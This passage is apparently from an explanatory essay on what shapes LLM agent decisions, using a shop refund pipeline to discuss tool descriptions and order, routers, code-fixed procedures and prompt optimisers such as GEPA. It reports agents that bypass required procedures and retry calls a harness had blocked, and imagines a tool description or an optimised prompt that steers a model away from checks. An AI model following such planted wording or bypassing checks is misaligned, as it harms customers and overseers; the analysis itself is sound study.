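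The shop's tools also differ in function, so its model has better grounds for choosing than these experiments usually allow. The results show that wording and tool order can settle a close choice, but they are weaker evidence of how often a model would pay a refund instead of looking up an order. Li and colleagues also switched extended reasoning off or set it to the minimum, and they studied single requests without running the tools.

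### With what arguments

Wrong arguments can come from the context, as when a summary contains an old order number, or from the way the schema defines them. For servers that must keep state between calls under the 2026 version of MCP, the official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a tool issue an identifier, which the model then passes back as an argument. The model could then introduce an error into routine bookkeeping by copying the identifier wrongly.

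Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, measured how much the form of the schema matters. They rewrote one set of functions in up to 32 ways and checked by program that each version could carry out the same actions. Eleven models attempted the same 2,748 tasks. In one version, a single tool replaced all the functions in a subject area, and the old function name became an argument. The shop's equivalent would be one tool called `order_action` with an argument that says "lookup", "refund" or "escalate". Combining the functions in this way lowered success by a median of 19 percentage points across nine open models. Some models kept requesting the old functions by name, had their calls rejected and never recovered.

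Another version required the model to look up a tool's methods and argument names before using them. Models then tended to run the right functions with wrong values, which produced no error message. Nesting the arguments or removing the descriptions made little difference to most models. The result for descriptions is compatible with Faghih and colleagues, because a model can manage without a description when only one tool fits the task.

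For Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues compared repairs in text, code and weights. With the original schema it completed 77% of the tasks.

| Change | One merged tool | Look up methods first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 7% |
| One sentence explaining the format | 64% | 52% |
| Code that forces a valid first call | 65% | 9% |
| Reinforcement learning on the original schema | 47% | 13% |
| Reinforcement learning on seven schemas | 79% | 75% |

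Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights towards outputs that earn a reward, here for completing the task. All three kinds of repair help with the merged-tool failure, so a successful repair doesn't identify a unique cause. The training also helped mainly with the schemas it included or similar ones, and did little for new kinds of change.

### Whose choice it was

Suppose the payment company has added "call whenever possible" to the description of its refund tool. If the shop's model pays without checking, the model made the decision, but a sentence that nobody at the shop wrote may have swayed it. The shop's own design choices were to connect to that server and to pass its descriptions to the model without reviewing them. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) makes the general point that developers, publishers and users may each shape different components of an agent, and that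 researchers have to vary one component at a time to find out which produced a behaviour.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers limited protection against misleading tool descriptions. Under an earlier version of its specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), clients should distrust tool annotations, which are optional notes on how a tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. The tool's main description comes from the same server, and Faghih and colleagues stress that nothing ties it to what the code does. In 2026 a proposal for annotations about trust and sensitivity was still a draft, according to an MCP working-group page.

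The effect of tool order is harder to attribute to anyone, because the person who set the order may never have thought that it could influence a refund. The current MCP specification recommends that servers return their tools in the same order each time, partly because a model provider can then reuse earlier computation. This is sensible, but it would also give any advantage of being listed first to the same tool on every run.

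Preferences in the weights can also change without notice. Blankenstein and colleagues saw unusually erratic results from DeepSeek in their first runs, and found that the provider had replaced the model at the same address without announcing it. A team affected by such a change could compare its code, prompts and tool descriptions from before and after, and find no difference.

### Remedies

For interchangeable tools, Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model list every tool that could do the job and let code pick one at random, so the final pick traces to a random number in code. The average of the service and position biases fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for GPT-4.1 mini. The smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. The method is useless for choosing between `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`, because the shop doesn't want that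 choice made at random.

Showing the model fewer tools can reduce ordinary errors. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time from lists whose length adapted to the request, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. Shorter lists also save tokens. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the definitions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. The component that shortens the list makes part of the decision, because the model can't choose a tool that the list omits.

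A remedy closer to the shop's problem is to state in each tool's description how much power it has. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) measured how often models resorted too early to a tool with more privilege than they needed. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 38.4% for Qwen3.5-397B. Adding each tool's privilege class and cost to its description removed between half and about two thirds of these choices in four larger models, and about a quarter in two smaller ones. The change takes only a few words, but it depends on those words being accurate.

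Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would be enough. They propose giving models records of how tools behaved in past use, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. They did not build or test this.

### Rewording the refund tool

The shop could replace "Use when a parcel is missing" with "Use only after `lookup_order` shows that the parcel was not delivered". Suppose, for illustration, that this lowers the refund tool's score in the formula of Li and colleagues by 3. With the original probabilities,

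$$p(\texttt{issue\_refund}) = \frac{0.7\,e^{-3}}{0.7\,e^{-3} + 0.2 + 0.1} \approx 0.10,$$

while `lookup_order` and `escalate` rise to about 0.60 and 0.30. Employees would receive three times as many escalated cases, although nobody touched the description of `escalate`. The formula assumes that the other tools gain in proportion. Blankenstein and colleagues found that real models aren't so orderly, and that swapping two descriptions sometimes moved the shares of tools whose text had stayed the same.

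The shop can measure the effect by running the saved context a few hundred times with each description. It should try several wordings with the delivery condition and several without it, because almost any rewording might slightly change how often the model issues unchecked refunds. If only the wordings with the condition reduce unchecked refunds, the shop has good evidence that the missing condition mattered. If the original sentence came from the payment company, the shop can continue tracing the decision there.

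The new wording could still fail when a summary leaves out the delivery status, because the model might assume the lookup was already done. Even at a probability of 0.10, one such complaint in ten would end in an unchecked refund.

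## When the model sets the plan, and when code does

Rewording a tool description changes one choice at one step. A plan sets the sub-goals, their order, what or who carries out each one (a tool, another model or an employee), and when the work is finished. For example, the plan determines whether the shop's pipeline looks up an order before it considers a refund. Researchers often call this a system's high-level policy, where "policy" means a rule for choosing what to do next.

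Let $g_k$ be the $k$-th sub-goal, such as "find out whether the parcel arrived", and $o_k$ the result of working on it. If code sets the order, then

$$g_{k+1} = f(g_k, o_k),$$

where $f$ is a function that somebody wrote. If the model sets the order, then

$$g_{k+1} \sim p_\theta(g \mid c_k).$$

The first formula describes the workflow version of the shop's pipeline, in which the lookup always comes first. The shop could instead write the procedure into the prompt as numbered steps, or tell the model only to resolve complaints fairly and leave the whole plan to it. The second formula describes both of these options, advice and full planning, because a procedure in the prompt is just more text in $c_k$.

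Coding agents often rely on advice of this kind. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a prototype called Ark, whose system prompt grew from 13 lines to 33 during development. One addition requires the model to read a file before proposing changes to it. ChatGPT's Work mode comes closer to leaving the whole plan to the model. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT got GPT-6, but you can't use it in Chat*, the user hands over a large task and ChatGPT works out how to approach it.

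Even when the model plans everything else, it may not decide when to stop, because harnesses usually limit the number of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using AI-assisted annotation. In one part of the data, the harness rather than an agent ended nearly half of the runs. Most of the failed runs already contained evidence that should have stopped them, but no component acted on it. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the model judged the job finished or the harness stopped the run at a limit.

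### Choosing who does the work

In some systems, a separate component called a router picks the model for each request. ChatGPT used one to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported by The Decoder, the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI later removed it for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, in an update on December 11, 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The router had also been sending users who showed signs of distress to models designed for such conversations, so removing it affected more than speed and cost. OpenAI justified the change by pointing to the default model's better safety scores.

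Configuration can also determine which model is used. An OpenAI help page for GPT-5.5 describes a setting that turns automatic switching on or off. With GPT-6, Plus and Pro users get the Sol model, while free and Go users get the weaker Luna, according to Engadget's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different answers because they have different subscriptions.

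Routers have had modest success at best. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores: 49 for picking a model at random, 68 for always using the best single model, 72 for the best router, and 92 for a perfect choice made with hindsight. The models complement each other well, but the routers often fail to pick the one that will answer a particular question correctly. When a pipeline with a trained router fails, the router's weights are another possible cause.

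In some robots, the planner and the component that acts are both learned. Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on Gemini Robotics 1.5 describes a planning model that splits a task into steps and passes each step, as a sentence, to a second model, which turns the sentence and the camera images into movements. The planner also checks whether a step has succeeded and decides when to start the next one. If the robot puts a can in the wrong bin, an investigator can use the sentence passed between the models to tell whether the planner chose the wrong bin or the second model missed the right one. If the planner chose correctly, the investigator still has to explain the behavior of a learned model, whereas in the refund pipeline ordinary code carries out the model's choice.

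### Why advice is weaker than code

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that code should set the order of steps instead of the model. Instructions in a prompt can't guarantee that the model will carry out any step, and the problem grows with the length of the procedure. A capable model will usually follow three steps, but with more than twenty rules it tends to stop following some of them by the fifth step. As a rough illustration, if a model follows each of 20 rules independently with probability 0.98, it follows all of them with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$.

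*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested whether a clearer procedure would be enough. It turned the customer service rules of an airline, a shop and a phone company into graphs, with a node for each step and arrows to the permitted next steps. In one version, GPT-5.4 received the graph in its system prompt and had to keep track of its own progress. In another, a separate GPT-5.4 call checked which steps were complete after each customer message, code stored the position in the graph, and the harness gave the agent the next required step. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts.

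| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Graph in its prompt | Progress tracked outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 46% | 48% | 62% |
| Shop (40) | 57.5% | 35% | 72.5% |
| Phone support (40) | 25% | 32.5% | 67.5% |

So the graph alone helped little, and it made results worse in the shop. Outside tracking may not have helped in the shop either, because its gain shrank to about two points on the full set of 114 shop tasks and was not statistically significant. On all 114 phone-support tasks, outside tracking raised success from 19% to 61%. This larger gain is consistent with the phone company's rules, since 54% of its requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two domains. Kang and colleagues also checked 160 phone-support runs against a list of required steps. The agent with outside tracking reached the right outcome and followed every applicable step in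 56% of runs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary agent.

Models still make many of the decisions under this arrangement. A model judges whether each step is complete, and code stores the result. The harness blocks an agent's first attempt at an unauthorised account change, but the change can go through if the agent ignores the correction and immediately repeats the call. In an audit, 10 of 18 failed outcomes occurred because the checking model handed the customer over too early.

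A check's timing matters as well as its accuracy. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker guarantees that a procedure is followed only if it runs before every action that could be the first departure from that procedure. In the refund pipeline, a check before `issue_refund` would stop a payment made without a lookup, but the model could still tell the customer that the parcel is lost before the lookup has been done.

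Rules in code can also check a plan that the model makes for itself. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) wrote such rules in a formal logic that can express order, such as "no refund before a lookup". A program checks each tool call against the rules before the call runs, without using a model to judge it. Blocking forbidden calls and warning the model improved compliance in five of the seven models they tested. They also trained a model with the compliance score as part of its reward, and its compliance on unfamiliar procedures rose by 17.5 percentage points. Blocking rules are better for tracing decisions because anyone can read them, while training moves the procedure into the weights.

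### The same procedure, one step at a time

A correct outcome doesn't show that the model followed the procedure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found runs with perfect outcome scores in which the agent did arithmetic in its text instead of calling the calculator tool that its instructions required. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined customer-service runs by three models and judged that 27% to 78% of the reported successes involved a violation, depending on the model and the domain. But GPT-5 did the grading, and the violations include false statements to customers as well as forbidden or missing actions.

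In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran 15,475 trials to measure the effect of taking control of the order of steps away from the model. They tested four models with public weights on 13 business procedures from the SOP-Bench benchmark, such as classifying dangerous goods or taking in patients. In one condition, the system prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, the model called a tool to get a single step, and had to carry out that step and report the result before receiving the next. Both conditions used the same wording for the procedure, with explicit tool names, thresholds and words such as "MUST".

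To tell whether a model had followed the procedure, they compared the set of tools it called, $T$, with the set the task was expected to need, $N$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T \cap N|}{|N|}$$

A trial counts as adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5. Grounded accuracy is the share of all trials that are both adherent and correct, so it excludes right answers that the model reached by a shortcut. The table covers 12 of the 13 procedures, because the other branches too widely for the threshold to make sense.

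| Model | Adherence, whole procedure → single steps | Grounded accuracy | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Adherence rose for all four models, and the share of trials in which a model answered correctly without following the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% to 0.2–0.3%. These shortcuts were much more common in some procedures than in others. When the whole procedure for checking the identity of businesses was in the prompt, shortcuts produced 31–49% of each model's correct answers, including 34 of the 71 from Kimi K2.5.

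The effect on accuracy depended on the model. Ministral, a small model, gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy. About two thirds of that gain came from answers it would have got right anyway but now reached through the procedure, and the rise in its overall accuracy could be due to chance. The three larger models, which could already reconstruct most of the procedure from the prompt, gave fewer correct answers overall. GLM 5 also lost 2.9 points of grounded accuracy, but this becomes a gain of 0.8 if every procedure counts equally instead of every trial.

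Runs also became more alike, but not for every model. GLM 5 used six different sequences of tool calls for the dangerous-goods procedure when it had the whole text, and only one when it received single steps. Ministral followed the procedure more often with single steps, but used about one and a half times as many different sequences. Giving instructions in a fixed order therefore doesn't ensure that a weak model makes the same tool calls in every run. Giving single steps also cost two to three times as much per trial, because the model reread the growing conversation at every step.

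Part of the improvement in adherence is built into the design, since the server withholds each step until the model reports on the one before. The measure is also loose, because it checks the names of the tools but not their order, arguments or whether the model used the results. If the shop's procedure expected two tools, `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`, the unchecked refund would have a coverage of 0.5 and would count as adherent.

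The result reversed for two models when Schabert and Peters used a stricter criterion that required every expected tool. Adherence fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. This result isn't conclusive either, because the benchmark doesn't list the tools that each task needs. If researchers infer the list from successful runs with either the whole procedure or single steps, the other approach looks worse by a similar amount. For Ministral, shortcuts fell under every definition that Schabert and Peters tried, but for the larger models the fall depended on the definition.

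It is also unclear which part of the treatment worked. Models in the single-step condition saw shorter instructions, couldn't look ahead and received some extra guidance with each step. Schabert and Peters had also corrected the procedures beforehand using records from single-step pilot runs on the same tasks, which may have favoured that condition. There is fairly good evidence that releasing one step at a time makes a small model follow a procedure more often. With a capable model, the shop would mainly gain a record of every step and would lose some accuracy.

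### Free choices inside a fixed order

Code can fix the order of steps without determining what happens inside them. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) built such a pipeline in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*. Constitutive models describe mathematically how a material, such as rubber or skin, responds to being stretched or squeezed. One language model, the Creator, writes a program for such a model. A second, the Inspector, checks the program against nine physical requirements, for example that the material must not create energy, and sends it back if it violates any of them.

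Code alternates between the Creator and the Inspector, so the Creator can't skip the inspection. Within its step, the Creator chooses the neural network's structure, its building blocks and how to train it. The Inspector's verdicts determine how many revisions there are. Adding the Inspector raised the share of finished programs that passed numerical tests of all nine requirements from 90% to 95% with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 47% to 60% with Kimi K2.5. Each configuration produced about 120 programs, so the gain for Opus is about six programs.

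Tacke and colleagues didn't let the Creator decide when it needed an inspection, because even the stronger model, working alone, produced an invalid program about one time in ten, and they didn't trust it to identify the invalid ones. They would relax the rule if models became better at evaluating their own work.

In a further test, the researchers gave the Inspector access to the numerical tests and told it to use them only when unsure. The pass rate rose to 83% for Kimi but fell slightly for Opus, to 93%. Opus was sometimes wrongly confident and didn't run the test that would have exposed the error. The researchers wanted to learn what the models understood, so they had a reason to let the models decide when to test. A pipeline built only for reliability could run every test in code and reject any program that failed.

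### When the procedure is wrong

The main argument against a fixed order is that the procedure may contain a mistake. A model that sees only one step will carry out the mistake, but it might detect a contradiction and work around it if it sees the whole procedure. Schabert and Peters ran into this problem in a pilot run of a customer-service procedure. In two steps, the check for whether a complaint needed escalating came before the check for whether it had been resolved, so the model matched "escalated" first. Accuracy was 14 points lower with single steps than with the whole procedure in the prompt.

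The records of each step showed where the runs went wrong. Another AI agent used them to put the questions in the right order within a minute, and the gap narrowed to 4 points. If the whole procedure had been in the prompt, the same fault would have appeared only as wrong answers, and somebody would have had to read the conversations to find it. But Schabert and Peters had an answer key that marked the failures, which a shop does not have. A faulty step in a shop's code could send every resolved complaint to an employee for weeks before anyone looked into it.

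Another of their cases makes the argument for giving the model freedom look weaker. A model that habitually takes shortcuts can avoid a fault in a procedure by accident, but it will also bypass sound procedures. In a warehouse procedure, a defective barcode tool gave the wrong answer in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that trusted it could be right at most 58.7% of the time. When given single steps, DeepSeek V3.2 followed the procedure and scored 45%. With the whole procedure in its prompt, it scored 57%, because it ignored the tool and read the barcode result from the input data. This avoided the defect, but nothing suggests that the model had detected it. The same model bypassed the procedure in nearly half of its correct answers on the identity checks, where Schabert and Peters report no such defect.

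The strongest evidence for letting the model see ahead comes from procedures with many branches. When the models received one step at a time, grounded accuracy fell by an average of 21.6 points for classifying videos and 14 points for one version of detecting referral fraud. These losses may be due more to this particular server than to fixed orders in general, because the server didn't use the tools' results to choose the next step. Schabert and Peters suggest adding that ability.

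In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of having a model follow a procedure in simulated support conversations. In one, the prompt contains the whole procedure. In the other, code evaluates the procedure's conditions after each tool call and gives the model the instructions and tools for the next step only. They scored how well the agent made the required calls, giving zero for any missing, extra or misplaced call. When everything worked, GPT-4o scored 0.87 with either arrangement. When a tool failed, it scored 0.86 with code in charge and 0.51 with the whole procedure in the prompt, where it often carried on despite the failure.

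The model is old, and the researchers work for a company that uses the code-controlled arrangement for more than 6,000 customer calls a day. The test also covers only problems that the procedure's designers had foreseen, since the right response to a failed tool was to skip every tool call that depended on it. These studies offer very little evidence that a capable model recognises a problem nobody has foreseen, such as the defective barcode tool, and departs from the procedure for a good reason.

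The shop can let code set some steps of the pipeline and the model set others. Its code could refuse `issue_refund` until `lookup_order` has run in the same conversation, and leave `escalate` available at every step. If the carrier's system mistakenly marks every parcel as delivered, the model can't correct the records, but it can pass a believable complaint to an employee. An unnecessary escalation takes a few minutes of that employee's time, while the coffee machine cost the shop 180 euros.

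## How models write and choose prompts for other models

People at the shop or the payment company wrote the instructions in the refund pipeline. In some pipelines, a model writes them, so a sentence such as "use when a parcel is missing" may have no human author. This can happen during a run, when one model delegates part of its job to another, or before deployment, when an optimiser rewrites the prompts to raise a score or a model designs the whole harness.

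### Instructions written during a run

A lead agent with a large task can start sub-agents, which are further model calls with contexts of their own. The lead model writes an instruction $u$ as an argument of a tool call, and the harness puts it into the sub-agent's context:

$$u \sim p_\theta(u \mid c) \qquad a \sim p_{\theta'}(a \mid B(u, d'))$$

Here $c$ is the lead model's context, $\theta'$ are the weights of the sub-agent's model (often the same model as the lead), and $d'$ are the design choices in the sub-agent's harness. If the harness passes on only $u$, the sub-agent starts with no other information about the earlier conversation.

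Suppose the shop's lead model writes "Find out why the customer's coffee machine has not arrived". The sub-agent doesn't receive the complaint, so nothing in its prompt shows that the missing parcel is only the customer's claim. It might find a notice about delays at the carrier and report the delays as the reason. Given the instruction "Check whether the carrier delivered this order" instead, the sub-agent would probably have looked up the delivery status. The lead model's choice of words could lead to an unjustified refund several steps later.

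*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an open-source coding assistant with a tool that runs several sub-agents in parallel, each with its own context and tools. Another tool lets the model hand the conversation to a different company's model, for example to have a cheap model search the code and a stronger one edit it. The assistant also builds a prompt by inserting the model's summary of a long session into a fixed template written by Sen, which includes instructions not to redo completed work and to rethink the strategy if the model keeps retrying the same approach.

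The fixed part influences what the model writes. Sen, a developer, reports from experience rather than measurement that asking the model to summarise the context led to poor continuations, and that asking for a chronological account with code snippets worked better. The assistant solved 62.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, but that score covers the whole system and doesn't separately measure the quality of the delegated instructions.

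Delegated instructions are at least easy to recover, because $u$ is part of the lead model's output. The shop can save $u$ and rerun the sub-agent with a different instruction. If the sub-agent then does a lookup, the shop has traced the error to the original instruction, but it still has to explain why the lead model wrote it.

### Searching for a better prompt

An optimiser writes prompts before customers use the system. Many developers do this with DSPy, a framework that Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, tested on five practical tasks. The developer declares the inputs and outputs of each model call and briefly describes its job, and DSPy turns the declaration into a prompt. An optimiser then looks for prompts that score better on a set of examples:

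$$\Pi^* = \arg\max_{\Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi),\, m)\big]$$

In this formula, $\Phi$ is the pipeline and $\Pi$ is the set of prompts in it. Each task $x$ and the information $m$ needed to score it, such as the correct answer, come from the distribution $\mathcal{T}$. The metric $\mu$ scores each result. The models' weights stay fixed. A rollout is one run of the pipeline, including the scoring, and the budget limits the number of rollouts.

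MIPROv2, one of DSPy's optimisers, changes both the instructions and the worked examples in a prompt:

1. Run the pipeline on training tasks and keep successful runs as possible examples for each component.
2. Have a model propose several instructions for each component.
3. Choose one instruction and one set of examples for each component, run this combination and record its score.
4. Update a statistical model of which choices go with high scores, use it to select the next combination, and return to step 3.
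5. When the budget runs out, check the most promising combinations on validation tasks and return the best one.

The Bayesian statistical model in step 4 starts by treating all choices as equally good and shifts towards those that have done well. In simplified form, it divides past trials into good and poor ones and favours choices with a high ratio $\ell(v)/g(v)$, where $\ell(v)$ and $g(v)$ are the frequencies of choice $v$ among the good and poor trials. An instruction that appeared in 40% of the good trials and 5% of the poor ones would have a ratio of 8. With 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples per component, there are 324 combinations for one component and 104,976 for two, so trying them all would take too much computation.

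MIPROv2 learns mainly from scores. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*, also has a model read what happened in each run:

1. Divide the examples into feedback tasks and validation tasks, and score the starting prompts on the validation tasks.
2. Choose a parent from the candidates that are best on at least one validation task.
3. Select one component of the parent, run the pipeline on a few feedback tasks (three in the experiments), and save the component's inputs and outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
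4. Give these records and the component's current prompt to a model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
5. Run the same feedback tasks with the new prompt. If the average score rises, keep the new candidate, record its parent and score it on all validation tasks.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, and return the candidate with the highest average validation score.

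Invented scores for three prompts on three of the shop's tasks show how step 2 works.

| Prompt | Lost parcel | Delivered parcel | Damaged item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.0** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | **0.9** | **0.6** | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A and B each have the best score on at least one task, so they form the set of possible parents, which Agrawal and colleagues call a Pareto frontier. GEPA picks B two thirds of the time and A one third, because B leads on two tasks and A on one. C can't be a parent, although it has the highest average. The usual definition of a Pareto set would include C, since neither A nor B is at least as good as C on every task. C stays in the pool, and GEPA would return it if the search stopped now.

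Keeping a prompt that works for one kind of case preserves a method that later rewrites can build on. Across four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this selection rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting the prompt with the best average.

### How well the optimisers work

Agrawal and colleagues used six tasks to compare GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. The pipeline searches Wikipedia to answer questions in HotpotQA and to check claims in HoVer. IFBench tests whether a model obeys constraints on its answer. In PUPA, the pipeline must get help from an untrusted model without revealing personal information. The other two tasks test mathematics. The table shows the test scores for Qwen3 8B.

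| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

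MIPROv2 had roughly the same budget as GEPA, while GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for every task. GRPO scored highest on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition problems, and the difference between GRPO and GEPA on the other mathematics test is too small to mean much. GEPA's advantage is clearest on search tasks, where the feedback lists the documents the pipeline has not yet found. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score rose from 53.0 to 58.7 with MIPROv2 and to 65.2 with GEPA.

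These are small models from 2025, and most of the GRPO runs trained only a small set of added weights. A check on HoVer that trained all the weights gave a similar result. The experiments show that rewriting prompts can compete with training while using a fraction of the runs, but not that it generally beats well-tuned training.

The starting prompt for the second search in HotpotQA was one sentence naming the input and output fields. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini has several headed sections and instructs the model to look for the missing information instead of paraphrasing the question. One of its examples is a search for the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. This detail probably came from a training question, because the fixed prompt for GEPA's rewriting model includes an instruction to add "niche and domain specific factual information". People wrote that instruction, and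 it makes such details more likely.

### When a model designs the harness

Models can also write the tools, memory and control code that other models use. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code rewrite entire harnesses for other models. After each attempt, the system saved the harness's code, scores and full execution logs in a folder, which the agent could search before deciding what to change next. A typical run tested about 60 harnesses.

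On a text-classification task, the median harness scored 50.0% when the coding agent could read the raw logs, and 34.6% when it had only the code and scores. Adding model-written summaries to the code and scores raised the median only to 34.9%. In another search, two early candidates combined changes to the program with changes to the prompt, and both did worse. The coding agent then used a form of attribution to decide what to edit next. It suspected the prompt changes that the two candidates shared, tested the program changes separately, and eventually found a safer addition that became the best candidate.

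It is harder to say whether such searches produce better harnesses or just fit the test tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 76.4% of tasks with the harness that Lee and colleagues found and 74.7% with a strong human-designed one, but the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on 34 tasks kept out of the search. The average score for three models was 63.2% both before and after the harness changed.

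*Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on unseen tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol built harnesses, which included instructions, tools and checks, for three other models on two benchmarks, one of office-style workflows and one that requires discovering scientific laws by experiment. It first practised on about a tenth of the tasks and wrote down general principles, each covering when the other model needs support, what to provide and how to use it. It then built a new harness for every remaining task.

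| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original environment | 51.4% |
| Principles given directly to the model doing the task | 53.3% |
| Harness built without principles | 56.4% |
| Harness built with principles | 65.3% |

GPT-5.6-Sol reads each task before building a harness, so some of the gain over the original environment may come from a strong model's work on the task. That can't explain the difference between the last two rows, because the same model built both sets of harnesses. However, Qian and colleagues ran each task only once per arrangement and didn't count the cost of building the harnesses.

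This method makes decisions harder to trace because the prompt and tools differ from task to task. If the shop used it, two customers with the same complaint could get different answers because GPT-5.6-Sol had built different harnesses for them. Reading the saved principles wouldn't be enough to explain the difference, since their effect may depend on which model uses them. One set raised scores on the science tasks by 13.4 points for GPT-5.6-Sol. When Gemini-3.1-Pro built harnesses from the same set, scores fell by 4.5 points, though the fall could be due to chance.

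Wang and colleagues also found that redesigning the harness during a run can help a great deal in unfamiliar games. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5. The agent could write tools while it played, including one that compares successive frames of the game. An investigator would therefore need the version of the harness in use at each step.

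### How a metric can discourage checks

When an optimiser produces a prompt, people choose the metric, the examples, the starting prompt and the model that proposes changes, but not the final wording. In the refund pipeline, those choices could be enough to produce a sentence that discourages checks.

Suppose the shop wants to close complaints quickly. Its metric gives 1 point if the pipeline closes a case with a refund and 0 if it escalates the case, and it subtracts 0.1 from a closed case that took more than one tool call. The shop tests prompts on the 30 complaints from the earlier example, 20 of them about parcels that were really lost. The carrier's records show 11 of the 30 parcels as delivered. One prompt makes the model look up every order, refund the 19 parcels without a delivery record and escalate the other 11. Another makes it refund everyone at once. Their average scores are

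$$\mu_{\text{check}} = \frac{19 \times 0.9 + 11 \times 0}{30} = 0.57 \qquad \mu_{\text{no check}} = \frac{30 \times 1}{30} = 1.$$

GEPA would show the proposing model several logs in which a lookup led to an escalation and a score of 0. The model might then write, "Customers who report a missing parcel are usually right. Resolve the case with your first action and avoid redundant lookups." The first sentence is true for these complaints. Nobody at the shop told the pipeline to skip the delivery check, and the person who approved the prompt might have read the second sentence as harmless efficiency advice.

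MIPROv2 could produce the same result without any such sentence. Quick refunds score highest, so they could become the worked examples in the prompt, and the model would learn from them to pay first.

A more careful metric can have the same effect if the examples are too narrow. Seong and colleagues propose ranking harnesses first by whether they complete the task, then by speed. If every complaint in the shop's test set concerned a parcel that was really lost, both prompts would pass every case, and the one without the lookup would win because it is faster.

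Lemos and colleagues provide evidence that the choice of metric matters. They had GPT-4o-mini look for faults in program code and let DSPy choose the examples in its prompt, using the same program each time. One search used recall as its metric, the share of faulty code that the model flagged, which does not penalise false alarms. The other used accuracy, the share of all code that the model labelled correctly. After the first search, 63.7% of the code that the model flagged was actually faulty, and overall accuracy was 70%. After the second, these figures were 75.5% and 82%.

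Agrawal and colleagues also reversed GEPA's goal and had it look for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME-2025. The prompts could not contradict the task or leave out necessary information. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the normal instructions. GPT-5 Mini's score fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer. Someone reviewing the prompt might have found the trivia odd, but would hardly have predicted such a large drop.

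### What prompt ancestry can recover

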